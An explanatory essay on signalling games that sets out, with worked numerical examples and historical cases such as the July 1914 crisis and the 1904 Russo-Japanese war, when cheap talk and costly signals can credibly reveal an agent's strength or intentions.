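# Cheap talk and costly signals between agents with unknown capabilities

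## Why an agent's strength and intentions are hard to know

Cheap talk and costly signals are two ways for one agent to tell another something the other cannot observe directly. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked. A costly signal is an action that conveys information because some agents would find it too costly or too risky to take. Both matter when one agent must decide how to treat another without knowing its strength or intentions, as when an employer assesses a job applicant or a government faces a rival in a crisis. Game theorists analyse these cases with the same small model, the signalling game. Its earliest versions were the economist Michael Spence's account of education as a signal of ability and the biologist Amotz Zahavi's account of animal display.

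*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) introduces the model with three everyday signals: the framed degree in a doctor's office, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic, and a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces heavy penalties, so a patient can take the degree as genuine, though it does not prove that she is a good doctor. The endorsement costs the manufacturer money and may damage the celebrity's reputation if the product is bad. The phone message costs next to nothing, and the friend can say anything in it.

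The sender is the player who knows something and who speaks, displays or stays silent. The receiver observes what the sender does and then acts. The sender's type is what it knows about itself that the receiver does not, such as whether it is strong or weak, or hostile or peaceful.

An agent's type can concern its capability or its intent. Capability, or strength, is what the agent is able to do, above all how likely it is to win a fight. Intent is what it would choose to do with that capability, including its resolve, or willingness to fight. A receiver may know a good deal about one and little about the other. Britain in the 1930s was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go (Fey and Ramsay 2010, *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*). In the autumn of 1950, the United States misjudged both China's intentions and its strength in Korea. Officials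 thought the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible, and in late November the American command still put the Chinese "volunteers" there at no more than about 70,000. By then China had moved over 300,000 troops into the country in great secrecy (Slantchev 2009, *Feigning Weakness*).

### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

Mistakes of this kind are expensive for everyone, which makes it odd that rivals do not clear them up by talking. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this oddity into the central puzzle about war. Suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two sides *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the prize. Side A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *a*, and side B prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Between those limits lies a bargaining range as wide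 as the two costs added together. So long as fighting costs something, there are deals that both sides prefer to it. (The argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon defends both assumptions as mild.)

Ignorance alone does little to explain why rational agents go to war. Historians often explain wars by saying that both sides expected to win, and the bargaining range vanishes if both are confident enough. But two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't, and they would find a deal better than war if they shared what they know.

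Fearon's answer is that each side wants a good share of the prize as well as peace. A side that seems stronger or more willing to fight than it is may win concessions or scare off later challengers. There are also reasons to hide things: a side that reveals its strength may lose the chance of a successful first strike, and a side that reveals its willingness to fight may look like the aggressor. Private information does its damage in combination with these incentives to misrepresent it. (Fearon's other main explanation, that a side growing in power cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain, needs no secrets at all.)

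Suppose a sender and a receiver dispute a prize of 100, and war would cost each side 10. The sender is either strong, and would win 70% of the time, or weak, and would win 40% of the time. War is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to a strong sender and 40 − 10 = 30 to a weak one, so each rejects any offer below that amount. The receiver makes a single offer, and the sender either accepts it or fights. If the receiver knew the sender's type, it would offer exactly 60 to a strong sender or 30 to a weak one, and they would never fight.

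The rival cannot see it. What it has is a prior belief, the probability *p* that it puts on the sender being strong before it observes anything. It can play safe and offer 60, which both types accept, and keep 40. Or it can gamble and offer 30. A weak sender accepts, leaving the rival 70. A strong sender fights, and the rival then wins 30% of the time at a cost of 10, which is worth 20. On average the gamble yields

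70 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 70 − 50*p*,

and this beats the safe 40 whenever *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.5 the gamble is worth 45, so the rival takes it, and half the time it finds itself in a war that destroys 20 of value. No one has miscalculated. The rival knew the risk and took it because the weak type is so much cheaper to settle with.

Suppose now that the sender can speak first, and that the rival would believe the words "I am strong" and raise its offer to 60. A weak sender who said them would then collect 60 instead of 30. So the weak type says them too, the rival learns nothing, and it offers 30 as before. Fearon proves a similar result for a model with many possible levels of resolve. Whatever the sender announces, the other side makes the same demand and the risk of war stays the same. The proof covers only outcomes in which the side making the demand does not choose at random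 among several demands. Fearon conjectured that this restriction was unnecessary but could not prove it. Sobel explains the general reason, which is that cheap talk has no effect when every type of sender wants the same response from the receiver.

The July crisis of 1914 followed the same pattern. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government could not stand by if Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia or took military action against it. The German secretary of state had discounted such talk three days earlier, writing to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The warning was true, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

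Fearon's example of hidden capability is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises, and Russia might have accepted one if it had been better informed. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning less likely by explaining how it planned to win.

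### What a receiver can learn from an action

A receiver who hears or sees something should ask how likely each type was to produce it. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a revised probability, the posterior belief. If the strong type sends a signal with probability *s* and the weak type sends it with probability *w*, then

posterior probability of strong = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

The denominator is the total probability of observing the signal, and the numerator is the part that comes from the strong type. When both types are equally likely to send the signal, *s* and *w* cancel and the posterior equals the prior, as happened with "I am strong".

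Slantchev (2017), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, applies Bayes' rule to a crisis in which a challenger may escalate and a defender then either resists or gives way. If the defender resists, a resolute challenger will attack and an irresolute one will back down. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the challenger is resolute, and that a resolute challenger always escalates while an irresolute one escalates one time in three. After seeing escalation, the defender should raise its estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), or 75%.

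The one-in-three figure was only an assumption. The challenger chooses how often to bluff (to act as a stronger type than it is), knowing how the defender will reason. Their strategies are stable in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, where each player does the best it can given its beliefs and the other's strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The receiver learns which type it faces in a separating equilibrium, where the types act differently, but learns nothing in a pooling equilibrium, where they act alike. In a partly pooling equilibrium, it can tell them apart only some of the time.

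Slantchev's crisis can produce two of these. The defender loses 10 by giving way and 15 in a war, and gains 10 by resisting a bluff, so it resists whenever it thinks the challenger is less than 80% likely to be resolute. Separation is impossible because if only resolute challengers escalated, the defender would always give way, and then irresolute ones would escalate too. If the prior probability that the challenger is resolute is above 80%, both types escalate and the defender gives way, knowing that it may be yielding to a bluff.

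With a 50% prior, the outcome is partly pooling. Irresolute challengers bluff one time in four, so escalation raises the defender's belief that the challenger is resolute from 50% to exactly 80%. At 80% the defender is indifferent about whether to resist, and it resists half the time, which makes a bluffer break even. If challengers bluffed one time in three, the defender's belief would reach only 75%, it would always resist, and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile. Escalation shifts the defender's belief further than words could because a bluffer who escalates may have to back down and lose 10. But resolute challengers also meet resistance half the time, so a quarter of these encounters end in war.

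Bayes' rule doesn't apply to a signal that no type ever sends, because it would require dividing by zero. The definition then lets the receiver believe anything on seeing that signal. This is a weakness in the concept, because it allows strange outcomes. For instance, nobody escalates, because the defender would take escalation as a sign of weakness. Slantchev calls this "threatening with beliefs" and sets it aside as unreasonable, since a resolute challenger has more to gain from escalating. Game theorists have proposed many further restrictions on such beliefs, and a signalling model's prediction often depends on which ones the modeller accepts.

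### Why unknown strength is harder than unknown resolve

The private information was resolve in the crisis game and strength in the bargaining example. The algebra is similar, but the prospects for peace differ. Suppose everybody agrees that the sender would win 55% of the time, and only its cost of fighting is private. An arbitrator can propose a split of 55 to 45, and both sides will prefer it to war whatever that cost is. Fey and Ramsay use an arrangement like this to prove that peace is possible when only costs are uncertain. They also show that in any bargaining procedure that never leads to war and leaves each side free to refuse a deal and fight, a resolute side must expect the same settlement as an irresolute one. If it expected more, the irresolute side would imitate it, with no risk of war to discourage the imitation, so a side can gain from its resolve only if some risk of war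 remains.

Unknown strength is worse because the sender's strength also affects what the receiver can expect from war. In the dispute over 100, a settlement that keeps the peace with both types must give the sender at least 60, since the strong type will take no less and the weak type will copy the strong. That leaves the receiver 40. Fighting would give it 20 on average against a strong sender and 50 against a weak one. If *p* is the chance that the sender is strong, the receiver expects 50 − 30*p* from war, which is more than 40 when *p* is below a third. In that case, no procedure, including arbitration, can guarantee peace while the receiver is free to fight. Peace is even harder to guarantee when war does less damage. If the damage to each side is 2 instead of 10, the receiver must be about 87% sure that the sender is strong before a peaceful split can satisfy everyone. Fey and Ramsay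 prove more generally that when both sides have secrets about their strength and war does little enough damage, every bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements carries some chance of war.

Uncertainty about intent can still lead to conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, study two players who choose at the same time whether to be aggressive, each knowing only its own cost of aggression. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent gains 5, that staying peaceful under attack loses 100, and that costs of aggression are spread evenly between 0 and 90. Only one player in eighteen has a cost below 5 and would attack no matter what. But a player with a cost of 8, who would leave a peaceful opponent alone, attacks for fear of meeting one of those. That raises the danger for players with slightly higher costs, who then attack too, and so on until everyone attacks. Every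 type wants the other side to be peaceful, so reassurance is suspect for the same reason that boasting was in the bargaining example. Baliga and Sjöström find, however, that talk can still help when determined aggressors are rare enough.

The historical record fits the theory better for resolve than for strength. If secrets about capability often drove crises, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have lowered their estimate of their own chances of victory. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, though leaders frequently revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. Real receivers also weigh evidence less evenly than Bayes' rule requires. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the United States judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies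 inferred intent from the other side's military inventory.

Still, a receiver can sometimes learn an opponent's strength before the fight. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* describes how John Wilder, the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862, kept refusing Confederate demands to surrender, each backed by assurances of superior force. By the last demand, an army of about 24,000 had actually arrived. Wilder replied that if the Confederates were as strong as they claimed, they could not object to letting him look. They took him along their lines, he counted the guns, and he surrendered without another battle.

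A receiver can have four reasons to believe a sender's claim about its strength or intentions. The two may share enough interests that the sender would gain nothing by lying. The sender may do something costly or risky that a weaker or less determined sender would not find worthwhile. It may commit itself by arranging to be worse off if it breaks its word. Or it may show evidence that it could not have faked, as a pianist proves her skill by playing. In Sobel's version of this example, though, she can prove only that she is at least that good, since anyone can play badly on purpose.

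## Testing whether a free claim can be believed

A free claim can still carry information if a mistake by the receiver would hurt the sender too. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who is applying to a company called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an easy one, and thinks Sally is equally likely to be able or not. If she is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the easy one, which would bore her, is worth 0. If she isn't, the demanding job would overwhelm her and is worth 0, while the easy one is worth 1. Sally can simply tell Rayco whether she is able, and Rayco can believe her because a lie would get her the job that is worth 0 to her.

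Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor Sally's work, so the job is worth 2 to her whatever her ability. She will then claim to be able either way, and Rayco learns nothing. The test for cheap talk is whether the two types of Sally want Rayco to do different things. Here they no longer do, although the claim is as free as before. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

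Talk can fail even when it passes the test. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words with care, and if her words are random, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is absurd in the first version of the story, where Sally shares a language with Rayco and has no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

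People may withhold information that they could credibly reveal. Suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and would earn more as the manager who picks the task than as an employee hired to carry it out. In one equilibrium, she reveals the answer before Rayco hires her. But that equilibrium requires Rayco to interpret even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. In ordinary English, Rayco would understand that as a refusal, so Sally can keep the answer to herself.

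Theorists still lack an agreed rule for choosing among such equilibria. The usual restrictions on beliefs after an unexpected signal eliminate none of them when talk is free. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) proposes a rule that works in this case. It compares whole equilibria by whether, if the types who prefer one of them switched to it, the remaining types would then have a reason to follow.

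### How much a biased sender can reveal

Many senders fall somewhere between the two versions of Sally. They want the receiver to know roughly the truth, but to err a little in their favour. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that such a sender can be informative only by being vague. In equilibrium, it divides the range of possible types into intervals and reports only which interval its own type is in.

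Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example in *Lecture 4*. The sender's type *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks an action *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants the action to match the type. The sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants an action higher than its type by *b*, a bias that both sides know.

Exact honesty cannot last here. If the receiver believed every message, a sender of type 0.5 with a bias of 0.1 would say 0.6. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.1, the sender would say 0.7, and so on. Vague messages stop this escalation because the sender can then exaggerate only by a large amount.

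Suppose there are two messages, "low" for types below a cutoff *x* and "high" for types above it. The receiver answers each with the midpoint of its interval, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two, so its favourite action, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

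With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the two messages lead to actions of 0.15 and 0.65. The type at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. Every lower type prefers to say "low" and every higher type prefers to say "high", so nobody has a reason to lie.

However many messages the sender uses, each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three intervals of length *x*, *x* + 4*b* and *x* + 8*b* must add up to 1, so *x* is positive only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, the sender can therefore use at most two messages. Two intervals fit only if the bias is below 0.25, and at or above that level every equilibrium is babbling. Because the intervals lengthen, modest claims are more precise than boastful ones. At a bias of 0.1, "low" narrows the type down to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7.

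Even this crude message cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031, and it cuts the sender's average loss by the same amount. So before it learns its type, a biased sender would also like to be able to tell the receiver more.

There is some reason to expect the two-message outcome rather than babbling. Under babbling, the receiver chooses 0.5. A sender of type 0 wants 0.1 and would do better by revealing its type, which the receiver might well believe from a sender with an upward bias. With two messages, this sender gets 0.15 by saying "low" and has nothing to gain from revealing its type. Wolitzky credits this argument to Chen, Kartik and Sobel.

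The impossibility of exact honesty also depends on a continuous range of types. If the only possible types are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a sender with a bias below 1/8 will tell the exact truth, because the smallest lie would overshoot what it wants by more than the truth falls short. With a bias of 3/16, a sender of type 0 would rather claim to be 1/4, so full honesty is no longer possible.

### Boasts and reassurances

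Claims of strength usually fail the test, as "I am strong" did in the dispute over a prize of 100. Such a claim is believable only if a weak sender would dislike the treatment that a strong one wants. A commander who asks which of two allied units can hold the harder position may get an honest answer, because the weaker unit does not want to be there. A rival deciding how much to concede cannot rely on the same claim, because a weak sender also wants a large concession.

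An agent that exaggerates its strengths may still be able to say credibly which of them is greater. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer should disregard any claim that the goods are excellent. But the seller doesn't care which one it sells, so it can credibly say which is better. In the example, where the goods' values and the buyer's alternative are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. If the seller even slightly preferred to sell one of the goods, however, that preference might determine what it said.

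Claims of peaceful intent have the same problem as boasts. In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against certain states even if they attacked with chemical or biological weapons, but it excluded states that sought nuclear weapons from the promise. Sandeep Baliga argued that the promise should change nobody's mind, because the United States would want to discourage other states from acquiring nuclear weapons whether it was aggressive or conciliatory, and would say whatever best achieved that. Andrew Gelman replied, in *Cheap talk and nukes* (2010), that governments would not make such statements if they were worthless. He suggested that a stated policy may sway voters or later struggles inside the government, and is costly to reverse. If he is right, the promise was not cheap talk in the strict sense, and it had more than one audience, which changes what a sender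 can credibly say.

Unlike a claim about strength, a statement about what the sender will do can change what the sender wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore add a second test, which is whether the message is self-committing. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. "I'm off to Eatery 2", from someone who wants to dine with a friend, passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, fails both.

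Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a message can pass one test and fail the other. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other, who has the rabbits to herself, gets 8.

Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and does the same, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "stag" either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the statement. Hunting stag is worth the risk for Calliope only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Artemis will do the same.

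Joseph Farrell had already replied in 1988 that the order of move and message matters. He conceded that Aumann's objection is compelling if Artemis chooses her move before her message. If she speaks first, "matters are rather unclear", because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by doing what she said.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both views with students in Barcelona. Pairs played Aumann's game for money, at three levels of risk to a player who hunted stag alone. When messages were allowed, one player in each pair first marked a form stating her intended move. Senders announced the stag move 95% of the time, and after such an announcement both players made it in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, both made it in only 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the level of risk. Reluctance to break a written statement does not alone explain the difference, because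 in a prisoner's dilemma run as a check, 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate and only about one in ten of those did so.

Charness also had some senders record their move before writing the message. With this order, play was closer to Aumann's prediction and not dramatically different from play without messages. Farrell seems to have been right that the order matters, even though it doesn't change the payoffs.

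Talk helped less in an experiment by Clark and colleagues, described by Charness, in which both players sent messages at once. They announced the stag move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. In a variant where a player hunting rabbits gained nothing if the other hunted stag, they made the stag move 77% of the time, so the temptation Aumann identified did matter. A player needed to be seven-eighths sure of the other in this experiment, as in the riskiest of Charness's games, so risk cannot explain why talk worked so much better in Barcelona. The difference might be due to having one speaker there instead of two.

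### Talking in an arms race

An arms race is a harder case than a stag hunt because some opponents may want to arm whatever happens. In the spiral of fear described earlier, a few such opponents were enough to make everyone arm. A reassuring message would seem to fail the test because every type of opponent would send it.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes a way around this problem. Players want a peaceful rival, but many also want to know what the rival will do so that they can match it. Some types care more about knowing this than others, and that difference is enough to make them say different things.

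In the equilibrium, both players speak at the same time, and each says either "Hawk" or "Dove". The "fairly tough" types, whose costs of arming are middling, say Hawk. The normal types, whose costs are higher, say Dove. So do the "very tough" types, whose costs are lowest, but they are lying. After two Hawks, neither side arms, because each has learned that the other is not very tough. After one Hawk and one Dove, both arm. After two Doves, the normal types stay peaceful, and the very tough types arm and take advantage of them.

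With the figures from the earlier example (a gain of 5 from arming against a peaceful rival, a loss of 100 from being caught unarmed, and costs of arming between 0 and 90), Baliga and Sjöström's conditions have a solution in which the very tough types are those with costs below about 23 and the fairly tough types have costs between 23 and 35. The average payoffs for one player of each kind show why none of them wants to change its message:

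| Player's cost of arming | Says Hawk | Says Dove and stays peaceful if the rival says Dove | Says Dove and always arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (very tough) | −9 | −27 | **−7** |
| 30 (fairly tough) | **−26** | −30 | −27 |
| 60 (normal) | −52 | **−34** | −57 |

Saying Hawk makes the player with a cost of 30 less likely to face a peaceful rival, but it ensures that the player is never unarmed against an armed rival and never arms against a peaceful one. It also helps the players who remain in the Dove group, because removing the middle types leaves a gap that the spiral of fear can't cross.

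Talk lets the two players in this example avoid an arms race about 39% of the time, which they would never do without it. If the gain from arming against a peaceful rival were 0.1 instead of 5, the figure would be about 82%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100% as the gain shrinks to zero, because determined aggressors then become extremely rare.

Baliga and Sjöström match the three kinds of player to historical cases. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to avert a battleship race. Churchill went on to propose a "naval holiday", but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went ahead. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one. The third case is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks. These cases show that such strategies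 exist, but they do not test the model, because Baliga and Sjöström picked them to illustrate it. The result fails if striking first brings a large advantage, because most players would then attack even a peaceful opponent, and talk would be as useless as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Talk can also fail when only one side can speak. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) study two groups whose members meet in a similar game, generation after generation. Before both act, an older member of one group may send a private message to a younger member of the other. "Bad" groups always choose conflict, while normal ones prefer peace if they are sufficiently reassured. The receiver cannot reply, so the sender learns nothing about what the receiver will do. The message can only change how likely the receiver is to cooperate, and every type of sender wants cooperation. Gyarmathy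 and Lukyanov prove that all equilibria with free messages are therefore babbling, and note that letting the receiver answer could make talk informative again.

Their other remedy is to make the peaceful message slightly costly. The message costs least for a normal sender who remembers a peaceful encounter, more for one who remembers conflict, and most for a bad sender. This is a form of single crossing, the condition that a signal costs relatively less for the type that wants to stand out. Only senders with peaceful memories then send the message, and the receiver sometimes cooperates when it arrives. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov state that the costs can be as small as one likes, but their formulas do not support this.

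Suppose mutual peace is worth 1, attacking a peaceful opponent 0.5, mutual conflict 0, and staying peaceful under attack −0.5. Suppose also that a sender who remembers conflict puts a 40% chance on the other group being bad, and that the peaceful message would cost this sender 0.03. The cost deters this sender from using the message only if a normal receiver cooperates no more than 10% of the time after hearing it. But a sender who expects so little cooperation does better by attacking, even if it sent the message in good faith, and the receiver then has no reason to cooperate. For the scheme to work, the receiver must cooperate at least half the time, which by the paper's formula requires a cost of about 0.15, modest but not negligible compared with the value of peace.

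### When lying has a price

Many messages that look free have consequences for the sender that come later or only if the message is false. One is the loss of a reputation for honesty. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in disputes of varying importance to them. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. A state therefore has a reason to admit that today's dispute matters little to it, so that others will believe it when a later one matters a lot.

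How strongly the fear of losing credibility discourages bluffing depends on the stakes, how much the state values the future, and how often bluffs are exposed. Suppose a successful bluff is worth 30 now, and credibility is worth 10 in each later dispute. If the state values each dispute at 80% of the one before, its credibility is worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + ..., which sums to 40. If the bluff is sure to be exposed later and the damage is permanent, the state loses more than it gains. If the chance of exposure is only 50%, the expected loss is 20 and bluffing is worthwhile. A state that expects to fall from power soon, or faces one dispute that matters far more than all later ones, has little reason to protect its credibility.

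*Revisiting Reputation* (2015) finds a close connection between a state's past actions and whether others later start disputes with it, which is some evidence that states remember. But the reputation it studies is for standing firm, which a state can have without being known for telling the truth.

Telling a lie may also be costly in itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost may come from auditors who catch and punish a false report, from the time a manager spends falsifying the accounts, or from a person's dislike of lying. In the model, the cost rises at an increasing rate as the lie gets bigger.

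As a result, almost everyone exaggerates and the receiver isn't fooled. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose firm does business with the company under review. Clients know that such analysts inflate their recommendations, so they discount them. If an analyst gave an honest rating, clients would think the company was worse than it is. Analysts therefore keep exaggerating, even though it harms them somewhat, just to stop clients from underrating the company.

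In the equilibria Kartik studies, a receiver can work out the exact type of a low sender from its inflated claim. High senders crowd together at the top, because the scale ends and they have no room left to exaggerate. With the quadratic losses used earlier, and a lying cost of *k* times the square of the overstatement, a sender of type *t* who reveals itself by claiming *m*(*t*) must satisfy

(*m*(*t*) − *t*) × *m*′(*t*) = *b*/*k*,

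where *m*′(*t*) is the rate at which the claim rises with the type. The equation balances the benefit of seeming slightly stronger against the cost of a slightly bigger lie. Starting from an honest claim by the lowest type, the overstatement grows towards *b*/*k*. With a bias of 0.1 and *k* = 1 it approaches 0.1, and with *k* = 2 it approaches 0.05. As lying becomes very expensive, Kartik finds, claims approach the plain truth. As it becomes almost free, more and more types crowd together behind extremely inflated claims.

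Lying costs may explain why people in laboratories tell more of the truth than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Kartik, citing Cai and Wang's 2006 work, notes that experiments often find "overcommunication", where more information gets through than self-interested players could convey. Farrell and Rabin report a similar result from a bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues, who let buyers and sellers with private information talk before they traded. The pairs captured more of the possible gains than theory allows for purely selfish bargainers, and Farrell and Rabin infer that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. But this honesty varies with the situation. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate and then did not.

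## Proving strength by paying a cost the weak would not pay

When a weak sender would lie about its strength, a strong one can still prove itself by doing something too costly for the weak one to copy. Suppose a sender gains 10 if the receiver believes it is strong, and each unit of some signal, such as a year of hard training or a day of military exercises, costs a strong sender 1 and a weak sender 3. The receiver believes a sender is strong if it sends at least *s* units. A weak sender that sends *s* units gets 10 − 3*s*, so it gains nothing once *s* reaches 3.33. A strong sender gets 10 − *s*, so it is willing to send up to 10 units. Any threshold between 3.33 and 10 therefore separates the two types.

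If each unit of the signal cost both types 3, they would give up at the same point and no standard would separate them. So even a very costly signal can give the receiver no information. To be informative, a signal must cost the stronger type relatively less, as single crossing requires.

The word "relatively" matters because the types may also differ in what they stand to gain. If a concession were worth 10 to a strong sender and only 4 to a weak one, a signal that cost both of them 5 would separate them. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies such signals in Crawford and Sobel's model of the biased sender by letting the sender destroy some of its own money in front of the receiver. With enough money to burn, the sender can reveal its type exactly, but doing so leaves it worse off. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, Kartik's formula implies that a sender of type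 *t* must burn 0.2*t*. Its average loss is then 0.11, compared with 0.093 when the receiver ignores its messages.

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) derived the separating condition for workers and employers. Half the workers, say, produce 1 and half produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Reaching education level *y* costs less able workers *y* and more able workers *y*/2, and in the example it does not make either group more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a standard *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers will not study to the standard if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and more able workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2.

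Every standard in that range confirms itself. An employer who thinks it takes 1.8 units of education to identify an able worker will find that everyone who reaches 1.8 is able, and will never discover that 1.1 would have been enough. The extra education is wasted. Even the lowest standard can leave everybody worse off than having no signal at all. Without a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, whereas with one the less able get 1 and the more able end up with less than 1.5, because they are paid 2 but their education costs them more than 0.5. No individual can escape this by refusing to study, because the employer would take the refusal as a sign of low ability.

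Spence had in mind people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The cost of the signal makes their claims believable, as the fear of losing credibility can make a government's claims believable.

### When the weak can afford to bluff

Now suppose the only available signal is 2 units in size. It costs a strong sender 2 and a weak sender 6, both less than the 10 at stake. Only 30% of senders are strong, and the receiver will concede if it is at least 60% sure that the sender is strong.

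The outcome is partly pooling, as in the earlier crisis between a challenger and a defender. A weak sender could make 10 − 6 = 4 by copying the strong if the signal always won a concession, so some of the weak bluff. Their share *w* is just large enough to bring the receiver's belief down to its threshold:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*w*) = 0.6, which gives *w* = 2/7.

The receiver is now indifferent and concedes just often enough for a bluff to break even. If it concedes with probability *r*, then 10*r* = 6, so it concedes 60% of the time.

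Out of 100 senders, 30 strong ones and 20 weak ones send the signal, and the receiver stands firm against 20 of those 50. A strong sender makes 6 − 2 = 4 on average. If a signal of 3.33 units had existed, a strong sender would have made 6.67, so strong senders would be better off with a costlier signal.

In this example, the share of weak senders who bluff depends only on how common strong senders are and how sure the receiver needs to be before conceding. A less costly signal leaves that share unchanged but makes the receiver concede less often. If the signal were a third of a unit, which costs a weak sender 1, two-sevenths of the weak would still bluff, but the receiver would concede only 10% of the time.

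Biologists call this outcome a hybrid equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) tests how easily it evolves in a simple model of begging. A young animal is either needy or healthy and can beg at some cost, and a parent decides whether to give up food. In the hybrid equilibrium, some offspring beg only when needy and others always beg, while some parents feed offspring that beg and others never feed them.

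Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game in which begging was costly enough for perfect honesty to be stable, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any of the starting populations ended up honest. They then ran 1,000 versions in which begging was not costly enough for perfect honesty, and partial honesty evolved much more readily. It evolved most readily when the cost of begging was low but not close to zero, which fits the example above, where a signal with a very low cost wins almost no concessions. They also let the offspring choose between a high-cost and a low-cost signal, and concluded that the hybrid outcome should be far more common than full honesty. These results show what evolution would do in games with random costs and benefits, but not how often real animals play such games.

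### Which equilibrium to expect

The 10-point example has a separating equilibrium for every standard from 3.33 to 10, and also an equilibrium in which nobody signals. Game theorists try to rule out some of these equilibria by asking what a receiver should infer from an unexpected signal.

The best-known answer is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Suppose everyone expects strong senders to send 6 units, and one sender sends 4. A weak sender would lose by sending 4 even if the receiver believed it was strong, because 4 units would cost it 12. A strong sender would save 2. So the receiver should conclude that this sender is strong. But then strong senders have no reason to send 6 units, and the same argument rules out any standard above 3.33. It also rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signals, since a strong sender could gain 6 by sending 4 units.

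This reasoning fails when the only signal is the one that costs 2 units. Suppose nobody sends it because the receiver would take it for a bluff. A weak sender could gain from sending it if the receiver conceded, so the intuitive criterion can't exclude the weak type. A stricter rule called D1 attributes the signal to the type that would gain from it under the wider range of responses. A strong sender gains if the receiver concedes more than 20% of the time, but a weak one gains only if the receiver concedes more than 60% of the time, so D1 attributes the signal to a strong sender. The receiver should then concede, which rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signals and leaves the one in which two-sevenths of weak senders bluff.

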